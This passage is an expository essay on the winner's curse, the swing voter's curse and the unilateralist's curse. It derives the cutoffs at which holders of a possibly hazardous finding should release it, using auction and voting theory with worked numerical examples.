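This is surprising because the price is just one company's bid, based only on that company's own estimate. Milgrom and Weber explain that the winning bid also reveals an upper limit on every other company's estimate. An observer who sees a price of 88 and knows the bidding rule can infer that the winner's estimate was 100 and that the other 99 estimates were lower. If the lease were worth much more than 88, at least one of the others would almost certainly have been above 100.

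Wilson proved in 1977 that, under certain conditions, the winning bid converges to the true value as the number of bidders grows. Milgrom (1979), in *A Convergence Theorem for Competitive Bidding with Differential Information*, identified the condition on bidders' information that determines whether this happens. No bidder needs to know the value, but very high estimates must be arbitrarily strong evidence. For any two possible values, some estimates must be a hundred times more probable under the higher value than under the lower one, others a million times more probable, and so on without limit.

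Evenly spread errors meet this condition in an extreme way, since an estimate of 100 is impossible if the lease is worth less than 88. With normal errors, the likelihood ratio rises gradually and without limit. If the prize is worth either +1 or −1 and errors have a standard deviation of 1, the ratio favoring +1 is about 7 for an estimate of +1, about 55 for +2 and about 400 for +3.

Laplace-distributed errors do not meet the condition. With the same two values and the same standard deviation, every estimate above +1 has a likelihood ratio of about 17. An estimate of +10 is no better evidence than one of +1, because a huge error is nearly as plausible as a large one.

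The red and green lights show why the limit matters. Suppose a lease is worth either 100 or nothing, with even odds, and each bidder sees a light that is right 75% of the time. A winning bid is evidence that one bidder saw green, which is three times as likely if the lease is valuable. It is also evidence that nobody bid more, which is at least as likely if the lease is worthless. Together, these facts favour the valuable lease by at most 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. No rational bidder will pay more than 75, even in an auction with a thousand bidders, so the price can't approach 100. Pooling the thousand lights would reveal the lease's value almost for certain, since about 750 would be green if it were valuable and about 250 if it were worthless. The auction price doesn't reflect most of that information.

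A later paper, *Revisiting the convergence theorem for competitive bidding in common value auctions*, narrows the result. It gives a counterexample in which the value can vary continuously and the price converges without Milgrom's condition. The condition is necessary when the possible values are separated from one another, as in the example with the lights.

Convergence can also fail if the number of bidders depends on the value. In *A Common Value Auction with State Dependent Participation*, Lauermann and Wolinsky (2016) study a seller who knows what the prize is worth and pays to invite each bidder, so an invitation is itself evidence about its value. Under some conditions the seller invites many bidders, but the price stays uncompetitive and reflects none of their information.

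Bidders may not know how many rivals they have. A company that wins with a low bid has probably faced few rivals, and having the highest of a few estimates is only weak evidence that its estimate is too high. Lauermann and Speit (2023), in *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors*, call this a "winner's blessing". Because of it, a higher estimate doesn't always justify a higher bid, and companies with different estimates may bid the same amount. People who hold a hazardous finding often don't know how many others have it either.

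### How a holder's problem differs

A bidder conditions on having the highest estimate, whereas a holder should condition on everyone else having withheld. Bostrom and colleagues use both descriptions for holders, but they aren't equivalent. Suppose four holders have errors of up to 12 and a flat prior, and one of them estimates the value of release at +6. If this is the highest of the four estimates, the average value is 6 − 7.2, or −1.2. Having the highest estimate doesn't make that holder decisive, because another holder at +2 might release the finding anyway. If the other three are naive, the first holder is decisive only when all three have estimates of zero or less, in which case the average value is −2.4.

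A bidder shades their bid partly to keep some of the prize's value as profit, and competition pushes bids up by limiting how much they can keep. In release, a holder who wants what is best for everyone has no such profit margin, so this upward pressure is missing.

A company that overpays for a lease by 7.2 bears the whole loss, and the seller gains the same amount. The lease still goes to a company that can use it as well as any other, so the mistake only transfers money. When a holder releases a finding worth −7.2, the release harms everyone, with no matching gain.

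Caution also protects a bidder better than it protects a holder. In the oil-lease example, a company that subtracts 12 from its estimate can't lose money however recklessly its rivals bid, because reckless rivals outbid it. But a holder who demands a higher estimate before releasing is still harmed if a less careful holder publishes.

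## What is the swing voter's curse, and why does a decisive vote carry information?

Voters who share a goal resemble holders more closely than bidders do. The swing voter's curse is the loss a poorly informed voter can cause by voting. Feddersen and Pesendorfer used it to explain why people leave parts of a ballot blank. In Illinois in 1994, about 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million voted on a proposed constitutional amendment, even though the amendment came first on the ballot. The effort of getting to the polls can't explain the gap, since the people who skipped the amendment were already there. Feddersen and Pesendorfer argue that people who know little about a question do better to leave it to those who know more.

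### An election with one informed voter

In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative whose cost is either high or low. All of them would want the alternative at the low cost but not at the high one. One or more voters know which cost is the true one. The others know only that there is a 90% chance the cost is high.

The smallest version has three voters, one of whom is informed. If the two uninformed voters choose the option more likely to be right, both vote for the status quo. They outvote the informed voter whenever the cost is low, so the group is wrong 10% of the time.

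If the cost is high, the informed voter and one uninformed voter both choose the status quo, which wins whatever the other uninformed voter does. If the cost is low, those two votes split and the other uninformed voter decides the outcome. That person's vote is therefore decisive only when the alternative is better, so they should vote for the alternative despite thinking it 90% likely to be the worse choice.

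But if both uninformed voters reason this way, the alternative always wins and the group is wrong 90% of the time. Each of them is then decisive only when the cost is high, and should switch back. The possibilities are as follows, with a coin toss settling any tie:

| What the two uninformed voters do | If the cost is high | If the cost is low | Chance of the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vote for the status quo | Right | Wrong | 90% |
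| Both vote for the alternative | Wrong | Right | 10% |
| One votes for the status quo, one abstains | Right | Tie | 95% |
| One votes for the alternative, one abstains | Tie | Right | 55% |
| One votes each way | Right | Right | 100% |
| Both abstain | Right | Right | 100% |

The two uninformed voters could do as well by voting in opposite directions as by abstaining, but they would have to agree on who votes which way, which abstaining doesn't require. Once both abstain, neither can improve the result by voting. A vote that matches the informed voter's changes nothing, and a vote against it creates a tie, which the wrong side wins half the time.

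### The proposition and its conditions

The full model adds partisans, who always support the same candidate. The remaining voters are independents, who want whichever candidate suits the circumstances. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that an uninformed independent who is indifferent between voting for one candidate and voting for the other does strictly better to abstain.

The proof requires an uncertain number of voters and some chance that any given voter is informed. It also assumes that voters of the same type with the same information behave alike, and that nobody uses a strategy that is worse than another whatever the rest do. (A technical condition is that the number of other potential voters is even and at least two.)

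Let *p* be the probability that candidate A is the right choice, and let a wrong choice cost 1. For an indifferent voter, the benefit of voting instead of abstaining is:

¼ [*p*(*R*_A − *W*_A) + (1 − *p*)(*R*_B − *W*_B)]

Here *R*_A is the probability, if A is right, that the right candidate is one vote behind, and *W*_A is the probability that the wrong candidate is. *R*_B and *W*_B are the corresponding probabilities if B is right. Ties among the other voters cancel out, because a vote for A would gain in those cases what a vote for B would lose.

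Informed voters support only the right candidate, so the wrong candidate is more likely than the right one to be trailing by one vote. Both differences in the formula are therefore negative, which makes the benefit of voting negative too.

This proposition doesn't cover an uninformed voter with a strong leaning. Feddersen and Pesendorfer note that in an electorate of fixed size, a strong enough prior can outweigh the information a decisive vote carries. In the example with the 90% prior it can't, because it is certain that somebody knows the truth.

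### Why a large electorate still chooses well

Feddersen and Pesendorfer find that elections can produce good decisions even when many voters abstain. In one example, 36% of voters always support one party, 28% always support the other, and 36% are independents, a tenth of whom are informed. The uninformed independents make up about 32% of the electorate. In equilibrium, some of them, about 8% of the electorate, vote for the smaller party and cancel out its disadvantage, while the other 24% abstain. The informed independents, who are only 3.6% of the electorate, then decide the election.

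In a small electorate, chance variation in who turns up could outweigh the votes of such a small group. As the electorate grows, this becomes less likely, and the probability of electing the candidate a fully informed electorate would choose tends to 1. That holds even if one party's partisans outnumber everyone else, since their candidate would also win if everyone were informed.

Naive voting can do much worse. If the two parties are evenly matched, few voters are informed, and the rest vote according to the prior, the outcome favored by the prior wins. With a prior of 90%, even a large electorate would be wrong 10% of the time.

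### When voting one's own opinion is a mistake

The difficulty can arise even without experts in the electorate. Most proofs of Condorcet's jury theorem had assumed *sincere voting*, in which everyone votes for whichever option their own evidence favours. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) found that sincere voting by everyone is not an equilibrium in their model, because a voter can sometimes help the group by voting against their own evidence if all the others vote sincerely.

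A proof in *Commitee decisions* (Laslier and Weibull, 2006) shows where the extra information comes from. Under majority rule, a vote matters only when the other votes are tied, and a tie can be evidence. Suppose nine reviewers decide by majority whether to publish a finding. Good and bad findings are equally common, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Each reviewer sees a light, which is green for 70% of good findings and red for 80% of bad ones.

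One green and one red light together are slightly more probable if the finding is good (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21) than if it is bad (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16), a likelihood ratio of 1.31. If the other eight reviewers split four to four, the ratio is 1.31 to the fourth power, or about 3. The ninth reviewer's red light has a ratio of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The product is about 1.1, so a reviewer who sees red should vote to publish. With seven reviewers, the product is 0.85, so the reviewer should vote against publishing. If both colours were equally reliable, a tie would cancel out exactly and sincere voting would be an equilibrium here for any odd number of reviewers.

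Laslier and Weibull contrast this with a rule that draws one ballot at random and follows it. Whether a vote is decisive then depends only on the draw, not on what the others think, so everyone can safely vote their own opinion.

*Sincere voting in large elections* (Acharya and Meirowitz, 2017) reverses Austen-Smith and Banks's finding by adding voters who receive no evidence. If these voters are willing to vote for either side, the two options must be balanced when a vote is decisive, so anyone who has evidence should follow it. Sincere voting therefore fails in many cases, but not in all of them.

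Following one's own light fails badly under the unilateral release rule. Suppose the five laboratories with lights that are right 75% of the time all publish on green. A laboratory that sees green is decisive only if the other four saw red, so the combined likelihood ratio is 1/27. With equal stakes, publishing on green makes sense only if the prior odds favour release by at least 27 to 1. At such odds, a laboratory acting alone would publish even on red. So whenever the light would change the decision of a laboratory acting alone, it is a mistake for all five to follow their lights.

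The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies this reasoning to several people who could each write a potentially harmful paper. Someone whose own evidence favours writing still holds back, even without hearing from the others.

How much a holder can infer from being decisive depends on how the others behave. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's survey *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999) includes a twelve-person jury in which a single vote is enough to convict. If the other eleven never vote to convict, the twelfth juror is always decisive and learns nothing from being so. Likewise, if the other four laboratories never publish, their silence is no evidence against release. With even odds, the fifth should then publish on green. At those odds, it is not an equilibrium for every laboratory to follow its light, or for none ever to publish. In the symmetric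 equilibrium, laboratories that see green publish only some of the time.

When estimates are on a continuous scale, holders can adjust their cutoff instead of randomizing. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) describes a juror's cutoff as the signal at which a juror who supposes their vote is decisive would be indifferent between the two verdicts.

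### The best common strategy is an equilibrium

Sincere voting can fail, but rational voters can still do at least as well as sincere ones. Andrew McLennan showed in 1998 that when people's interests are fully shared, the best strategy they could all use is also an equilibrium.

Suppose a group uses its best common strategy, but one member could do better by changing alone. Because the members share the same interests, that change would help everyone. All the members could then make the change with the same small probability. Occasionally one member would change, which helps, and two would very rarely change at once. This common strategy would be better than the best one, which is impossible.

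In the three-voter election, the group is right 90% of the time when both uninformed voters choose the status quo. If one switches to the alternative, this rises to 100%, but if both switch, it falls to 10%. If each independently switches with a probability of 10%, exactly one switches 18% of the time and both switch 1% of the time. The group is then right 91% of the time, so always voting for the status quo isn't the best common strategy.

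An equilibrium can also be bad. Laslier and Weibull point out that if everyone in a group of three or more always votes the same way, no single vote matters and nobody has a reason to change. Under the release rule, two holders who always release are in the same position, because neither alone can keep the finding secret.

McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, uses McLennan's result to argue that voters don't have to think about the rare case where one vote decides a large election. They can ask instead which kinds of voter the group would want to take part, and act accordingly. Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray (2014), in *The Marginal Voter's Curse*, find that poorly informed voters have a reason to abstain even when policy depends on the winning margin, because their votes dilute the information in the others. Participants in the experiment reported in *The Swing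 Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* mostly behaved as the theory predicts.

### An uninformed holder among informed ones

Under the release rule, withholding works like abstaining, because a holder who withholds leaves the decision to the others. Suppose one of the five laboratories knows the true value of a finding and will publish it if and only if publication is good. The other four know only the prior.

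The informed laboratory publishes the finding if release is good, so publication by anyone else changes nothing. If release is bad, the informed laboratory withholds the finding, and an uninformed laboratory that publishes may be the only one to do so. An uninformed laboratory's decision to publish is therefore decisive only when release is bad.

So an uninformed laboratory should withhold even if it thinks the finding is 90% likely to be good. If a good release is worth +1 and a bad one −1, and all four uninformed laboratories withhold, the expected result is 0.9, because the finding comes out only when it is good. If one of them publishes, it falls to 0.8. With a prior of 99%, the loss is smaller, but publishing still brings no gain.

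An uninformed holder has a stronger reason not to release than an uninformed voter has to abstain. Whether the voter should abstain depends on what the other uninformed voters do, and sometimes the voter should vote to offset them. The holder never does better by releasing, whatever the other uninformed holders do.

This argument holds only if the informed laboratory is free and willing to publish. If its employer forbids publication, its silence is not evidence about the finding. It may also publish late, in which case some of the benefit of an early release is lost because the other laboratories held back.

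### When perhaps nobody knows the truth

In practice a holder can rarely be sure that somebody else knows the answer. Let *r* be the probability that at least one other holder does, and suppose this is the same for good and bad findings. Let *p* be the prior probability that release is good, *G* the gain from a good release and *H* the harm from a bad one. If the other uninformed holders withhold, a release is decisive in two cases. Either the finding is good and nobody knows it, or the finding is bad. Releasing is then worthwhile only if:

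*p*(1 − *r*)*G* > (1 − *p*)*H*

The others' silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 − *r*. With equal stakes, the prior needed to justify release is:

| Chance that another holder knows the truth | Prior probability needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | Above 50% |
| 50% | Above 67% |
| 90% | Above 91% |
| 99% | Above 99% |
| 100% | No prior short of certainty is enough |

A holder with a 90% prior should withhold once the chance of an informed holder exceeds about 89%. If every other holder independently has a 20% chance of knowing the truth, the holder should still release when there are nine others but withhold when there are ten.

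The other holder may also be well informed without being certain. If that holder's judgment is right 95% of the time and they act on it, their silence has a likelihood ratio of 5/95, or 1/19, which turns prior odds of 9 to 1 in favour of release into odds of about 2 to 1 against. If they are right only 80% of the time, the ratio is 1/4 and the odds still favour release. With equal stakes, a holder whose prior is 90% should defer to someone who is right more than 90% of the time.

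### When everyone knows something

Voters in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model either know the truth or know nothing beyond the prior. In McMurray's model, a voter's expertise is the probability that their opinion is right, and it can take any value from 50% (a coin toss) to 100%. Each voter knows their own expertise.

Suppose *T* is the expertise at which a voter is indifferent between voting and abstaining. A vote for the wrong side is more likely to be decisive than a vote for the right side, because the right side more often leads by one vote than trails by one. In a large electorate, the first probability divided by the second approaches the square root of *E*/(1 − *E*), where *E* is the average expertise of those who vote. The voter is indifferent when their odds of being right exactly offset this disadvantage:

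*T*/(1 − *T*) = √(*E*/(1 − *E*))

If expertise is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, *T* is about 71%. About 59% of people vote, including some whose expertise is below the average of 75%. They keep voting even when the electorate contains any number of people who know far more. Even if a fifth of the electorate is infallible and the rest have evenly spread expertise, McMurray's equation gives a cutoff of about 79% and a turnout of about 54%. (McMurray's own figures are 75% and 60%, but they weight infallible people by their share of the electorate and not by their larger share of those who vote.)

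McLennan's result implies that when voting is costless, the best turnout for the group is also an equilibrium. Making everyone vote would lower the average quality of the votes, while excluding moderately informed voters would lose useful evidence. Because every ballot counts equally, people can give more weight to those who know more only by abstaining.

This tolerance for moderate expertise comes from majority rule. However large the electorate, a decisive vote implies only that the margin was one vote or less, so the evidence that the voter is mistaken levels off. Under the release rule, the evidence that a holder is mistaken keeps growing with the number of holders. In the example where every laboratory publishes on green, silence from four others favours "bad" by 81 to 1, and silence from nine favours it by almost 20,000 to 1.

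## How favourable must an estimate be before a holder should release?

A holder who knows only their own estimate should release if it is above a cutoff, and the cutoff rises with the number of holders. When true values and errors both follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the cutoff is 0.54 for two holders and about 1 for four. These figures come from assuming that one's choice is decisive, meaning that no other holder releases, and not just from trusting one's own estimate less.

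### Why ordinary Bayesian caution is not enough

A Bayesian holder combines an estimate with a prior belief about findings of the same kind. If the prior is a normal curve centred on zero, the expected value of release given an estimate *x* is:

*x* × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

(The variance is the square of the standard deviation.) Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage*, because it pulls every estimate towards the prior average. If both standard deviations are 1, shrinkage halves the estimate, so the laboratory that estimated its finding at +0.4 expects release to be worth +0.2 and still publishes. The multiplier is always between 0 and 1, so it can't turn a positive number into a negative one. The cutoff therefore stays at zero however noisy the estimates are, and holders who shrink their estimates release exactly as often as naive ones.

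A lower prior mean raises the cutoff. If findings of this kind are worth −0.5 on average, a holder acting alone should release only if the estimate is above +0.5. But shrinkage gives the same cutoff however many holders there are, because it corrects for most findings being bad but makes no allowance for the other holders. With two holders and this prior, the right cutoff is about 0.89.

Shrinkage does correct a closely related problem, which Smith and Winkler (2006) describe in *The Optimizer's Curse*. A decision maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option tends to disappoint, because the highest estimate is probably too high. The essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook example in which every option has a true value of zero and the estimation errors have a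 standard deviation of 1. The average disappointment is about 0.85 with three options and about 2 with thirty.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink all the estimates towards a prior before choosing. This can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 whose error has a standard deviation of 1 shrinks only to 1, so the second option now ranks higher. If the prior is right, the chosen option is on average worth what the decision maker expects.

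The prior may be wrong, and a reader of the essay objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes Smith and Winkler's method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Such methods treat the options as draws from a common distribution, whose shape the analyst can estimate from the options.

Shrinkage works for the optimizer's curse because the decision maker sees all the estimates. Once they have used every estimate to form a belief, learning which one is highest tells them nothing new. A holder sees only their own estimate, so they learn something new from the fact that the others all withheld, and shrinking their estimate doesn't account for it. If the laboratory at +0.4 could see all five estimates from the original example, it would expect release to be worth −0.7 and would need no further correction.

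### The cutoff condition

Suppose there are *N* holders, and each holder except one releases if their own estimate is above *T*. The remaining holder's choice matters only if all the others withhold. In that case, releasing gains *V*, the true value, and withholding gains nothing. So the expected gain from releasing is positive exactly when *V* is positive on average in the cases where all the others withhold.

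For a holder with estimate *x*, the probability of each possible value in those cases is proportional to:

prior(*V*) × *f*(*x* − *V*) × *F*(*T* − *V*)^(*N* − 1)

The first factor is how plausible the value *V* was beforehand. The second is the likelihood of the error that would turn *V* into *x*, given by the height of the error curve, *f*. In the third, *F*(*T* − *V*) is the chance that one other holder's estimate falls below the cutoff, and raising it to the power *N* − 1 gives the chance that all of them do, if their errors are independent. The third factor is small when *V* is high, because somebody else would probably have released a good finding, so it shifts the belief towards lower values.

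The holder should release if the average value under this belief is above zero. In a symmetric equilibrium everyone uses the same cutoff, so a holder whose estimate equals *T* must expect release to be worth zero. Setting *x* equal to *T* and solving gives the cutoff.

Bostrom and colleagues reach the same cutoff from the group's side. They look for the *T* that maximizes the expected result when everyone uses it, which for symmetric errors is the average of *V* × [1 − *F*(*T* − *V*)^*N*] over the prior. Differentiating this with respect to *T* and setting the result to zero gives:

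∫ *V* × prior(*V*) × *f*(*T* − *V*) × *F*(*T* − *V*)^(*N* − 1) d*V* = 0

This is the condition that a holder at the cutoff expects release to have zero net value. The agreement is an instance of McLennan's result that the best common strategy is also an equilibrium. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) proved it for holders who can each act alone, and added that a group able to give its members different roles might do better.

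The condition is simpler if a finding can only be good or bad. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, derive it for jurors who each form a graded opinion of the defendant's guilt. Replacing "convict" with "release", and letting one vote be enough, their equation becomes:

[*f*(*T* | good) / *f*(*T* | bad)] × [*F*(*T* | good) / *F*(*T* | bad)]^(*N* − 1) = (1 − *p*)*H* / *pG*

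As before, *p* is the prior probability that release is good, *G* the gain if it is and *H* the harm if it isn't. The left side is the likelihood ratio of the holder's estimate multiplied by that of everyone else's silence.

With five laboratories, a finding equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the right side is 1 and the cutoff is about 1.14. An estimate of 1.14 is 9.8 times as probable if the finding is good as if it is bad. Any other laboratory's estimate falls below 1.14 for 56% of good findings and 98% of bad ones, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.565. Four such silences have a combined ratio of about 0.10, which cancels the 9.8. If a bad release would do ten times as much harm as a good one does good, the cutoff rises to 1.70, compared with 1.15 for a laboratory acting alone.

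Duggan and Martinelli prove that exactly one cutoff satisfies the equation, provided that higher estimates are never weaker evidence that release is good, and that some estimates would persuade a holder acting alone to release and others would persuade it not to. Holders who see only a red or green light usually can't use a cutoff and have to randomize. At even odds and equal stakes, with lights that are right 75% of the time, each of five laboratories should publish on green 43% of the time, and each of fifteen should do so 15% of the time. Armstrong points out that if the others follow this rule, one laboratory can change its own probability without affecting the expected result. With graded estimates, a holder is indifferent only if its estimate falls exactly at the cutoff, which almost never happens.

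### Two holders, worked by hand

Suppose again that true values and errors both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If one holder's estimate is *x* and the other's is *y*, the expected value of release is (*x* + *y*)/3, because the prior counts as a third estimate, equal to zero.

A holder doesn't know the other holder's estimate, *y*, but can suppose that it is below the cutoff. At the right cutoff *T*, the expected value of releasing is zero, so *y* must average −*T* when the other holder withholds.

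If the cutoff is 0.5 and a holder's estimate is exactly 0.5, the other holder's estimate is on average half as large, 0.25, with a standard deviation of 1.22. When the other estimate is below 0.5, it averages −0.57. This outweighs the holder's own +0.5, so the holder should withhold, and the cutoff is too low. With a cutoff of 0.6, the other estimate averages −0.49 when it is below the cutoff. This does not outweigh +0.6, so the cutoff is too high. With a cutoff of 0.54, the corresponding average is −0.54, and the two estimates cancel.

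The equation is *T* = 0.816 × *φ*(0.408*T*)/*Φ*(0.408*T*), where *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point and *Φ* is the area under the curve to the left of that point. Its solution, *T* ≈ 0.54, matches the figure Bostrom and colleagues report for two agents.

### Larger groups

Bostrom and colleagues give a cutoff of 1 for four agents. The middle column below shows the cutoffs found by solving the same condition for other group sizes, and the right-hand column shows the average highest error.

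| Number of holders | Cutoff | Average highest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.51 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.49 | 2.51 |

The two columns are nearly the same because a holder exactly at the common cutoff who supposes that everyone else is below it is also supposing that their own estimate is the highest. With a flat prior, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by the average highest error, so release breaks even when the estimate equals that error. An oil company makes the same adjustment when it subtracts 7.2 from its estimate to break even. A prior centred on zero lowers the cutoff only slightly.

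As a rule of thumb, a holder can therefore subtract the average highest error for a group of that size from its estimate and release only if the result is positive. This correction is proportional to the size of the errors, so it is larger when findings are hard to judge. With two holders, the cutoff is between 0.51 and 0.56 times the standard deviation of the errors, however widely the true values vary.

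In the original example, the highest laboratory estimate was +0.4. That is well below the cutoff of 1.13 for five holders, so all five would withhold and the finding worth −1 would stay secret.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can apply the method, because people have limited ability to calculate and the value of an initiative rarely comes as a single number to compare with a cutoff. The rule of thumb removes most of the calculation but not the second difficulty, since a laboratory still has to judge how far above zero its estimate is compared with the errors that similar laboratories typically make.

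### Having the highest estimate and being decisive

The 2013 working paper also prints a formula for updating a belief about *V* on "winning", which it defines as being the deciding agent. The formula contains a mistake. It gives the probability of winning at each true value as:

P(win | *V*) = ∫ *f*(*x* − *V*) × *F*(*x* − *V*)^(*N* − 1) d*x*

The integral runs over every estimate *x* that the holder might have had. If *e* is the error *x* − *V*, the integral becomes that of *f*(*e*) × *F*(*e*)^(*N* − 1), which equals 1/*N* whatever *V* is. Somebody must have the highest estimate and all the holders are alike, so each has one chance in *N* of having it. Updating on an event that is equally likely at every value of *V* leaves the prior unchanged, so a holder who followed the formula would learn nothing from winning or from their own estimate.

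The remedy is to drop the integral and keep the holder's actual estimate fixed, as in the condition derived above. The mistake doesn't affect the published cutoffs, because Bostrom and colleagues calculate those from the separate, correct formula for the group's expected result.

The printed formula also wrongly uses *F*(*x* − *V*), the chance that another holder's estimate is below the holder's own, instead of *F*(*T* − *V*), the chance that it is below the other holder's cutoff. A holder with the highest estimate isn't always decisive, because somebody else may also release. A holder can also be decisive without having the highest estimate. For example, if the other holder has a cutoff of 1 and an estimate of 0.8, a holder with an estimate of 0.5 is decisive.

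A holder can suppose either that their own estimate is the highest or that all the others have withheld. When everyone shares a cutoff, the two suppositions are equivalent for an estimate exactly at that cutoff, so either one gives a cutoff of 0.54 for two holders. They differ for estimates above it. A holder with an estimate of 2 expects release to be worth 0.85 if theirs is the higher estimate, but only 0.57 if the other holder has withheld. They should release in both cases. Confusing the two suppositions leads to wrong decisions when the others use a different cutoff, because supposing that one's own estimate is the highest gives 0.54 regardless of how the others behave.

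### When the others are naive or too cautious

The right cutoff depends on the cutoffs that other people use. With two holders and the same prior and errors as before, the best replies are:

| Other holder's cutoff | Best cutoff in reply |
|---|---|
| −1 (releases even some findings they think bad) | 1.55 |
| 0 (naive) | 0.84 |
| 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| Never releases | 0 |

Duggan and Martinelli's analysis implies that the same pattern holds for groups of any size. The more cautious the other holders are, the lower one's own cutoff should be. If a naive holder withholds, their estimate must have been zero or less, which is a clear sign that the finding may be bad. A very cautious holder withholds nearly everything, so their decision to withhold carries little information, and that of a holder who never releases carries none.

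The 0.84 comes from the same calculation as before. A holder whose estimate is 0.84 would expect the other's estimate to average 0.42, with a standard deviation of 1.22. When the other's estimate is below zero, it averages −0.84, which cancels the holder's own estimate.

A single careful holder among naive ones has to be much more cautious in larger groups. The best cutoff is 1.66 against two naive holders, 2.48 against three and 3.29 against four. If a finding is worth +1, four naive holders all withhold it less than once in a thousand times, but if it is worth −1, they all withhold it about half the time. A fifth holder's decision to release therefore changes the outcome almost only when release is bad.

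So a laboratory with an estimate of +1.5 should publish if the other four use the common cutoff of 1.13 and withhold if they are naive. A laboratory with an estimate of +0.5 should withhold in both cases, but it should publish if an official secrecy rule prevents the others from ever publishing. The right cutoff can therefore differ even between fields with the same number of holders and the same spread of errors.

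Often a holder won't know which kind of people the others are. The holder can then average the probability of silence over the possible kinds, separately for each value of *V*, and use that average in place of *F*(*T* − *V*)^(*N* − 1).

### When the number of holders is unknown

Holders often have to guess how many other holders there are. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. They acknowledge that the calculation typically requires estimating the number of agents, and that allowing for uncertainty about that number makes the model far more complicated.

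The holder replaces *F*(*T* − *V*)^(*N* − 1) with its average over the possible numbers of other holders. Putting the average number of holders into the original expression instead can give a badly wrong answer.

In the earlier example, where a finding is worth either +1 or −1 with even odds, the common cutoff is 0.82 if a laboratory knows that two others hold the finding. If it instead thinks there are equally likely to be no others or four others, the average is still two, but the common cutoff is only 0.25, provided all the holders have the same beliefs. A laboratory is certain to be decisive if it is alone, but much less likely to be if it has four rivals. At this cutoff, a laboratory that assumes it is decisive should therefore raise its probability of being alone from 50% to 80%. If it is alone, there are no other holders whose silence would count against its estimate.

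This matters less when there are almost certainly some other holders. Duggan and Martinelli mention work by the economist Roger Myerson on elections in which the number of voters is random and follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. If the number of other holders follows such a distribution with an average of four, the chance that they all withhold is:

exp(−4 × [1 − *F*(*T* − *V*)])

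The common cutoff is then 0.97, compared with 1.14 when there are known to be exactly four others.

Having the finding is also evidence about how many others have it. Suppose a field has five laboratories, and it is equally likely that all of them have made a discovery or that only one has, picked at random. Any given laboratory was certain to make the discovery in the first case and had a one-in-five chance in the second. For a laboratory that has made it, the odds of having four rivals are therefore 5 to 1 rather than even, which raises the common cutoff from 0.25 to 0.77. A laboratory that overlooks this will overestimate the chance that it is alone and publish too readily.

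The number of holders may also depend on whether the finding is good, just as the number of bidders depends on the prize's value in the auctions that Lauermann and Wolinsky (2018) study. Suppose dangerous findings tend to be easy to make, so that all five laboratories make a bad one but only one, picked at random, makes a good one. A laboratory is then five times as likely to have the finding if it is bad, so having it is evidence that it is bad, even before the laboratory estimates its value. If valuable findings attract more researchers, having the finding is instead evidence that it is good.

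### Supposing silence and observing it

So far, holders have only supposed that the others withheld. Sometimes a holder can see that they did, perhaps because each laboratory has announced its decision. The cutoff already takes this into account, so seeing it is no reason for further caution. A holder who has applied the cutoff of 0.54 and then learns that the other holder used the same cutoff and withheld should not raise it again, because the first holder's decision only mattered if the other withheld.

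The same is true if only some of the others have decided. A laboratory that has seen two of its four rivals withhold has to suppose that the other two will too, so the cutoff for five holders still applies.

Learning the others' actual estimates is different, because a decision to withhold doesn't show how close it was. Suppose two holders have estimates of +0.4 and −0.3. If they don't communicate, both withhold. If they compare estimates, the expected value is (0.4 − 0.3)/3, or about +0.03, so release is just worthwhile. If the second estimate were −2 instead, comparing would confirm that they should withhold.

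The other laboratories may also be silent for reasons unrelated to anybody's estimate. They may still be checking their results, never have made the discovery, or be under orders not to publish. *When consensus acquits* analyses a similar problem with judges. A bench under outside pressure to convict convicts unanimously whether or not the defendant is guilty, so somebody who sees only the votes should take unanimity partly as a sign of pressure.

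A small chance of such pressure greatly lowers the estimate a holder needs before publishing. If findings are again worth +1 or −1, and four naive laboratories all withhold independently, their silence favours "bad" by about 790 to 1, and a fifth laboratory should publish only if its estimate is above 3.34. If there is instead a 10% chance that a single order has silenced all four, whatever they think of the finding, their silence favours "bad" by only 5.5 to 1, and the cutoff falls to 0.85.

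Beyond a certain point, silence from more laboratories is even weaker evidence. With the same 10% chance of a general order, silence from twenty naive laboratories favours "bad" by only 1.3 to 1. If twenty naive laboratories were free to publish, at least one usually would, even if the finding were bad, so a general order becomes the likelier explanation for their silence.

Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would do no good, so Ellsberg would not have leaked them if he had followed an imagined vote among those colleagues. Conditioning on being decisive gives a less definite answer, because it depends on why the colleagues stayed silent. Their silence was strong evidence against leaking if they would have leaked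 the papers had they thought it right, but hardly any evidence if fear of prison would have kept them quiet whatever they thought.

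## If every holder reasons this way, how often is the group still wrong?

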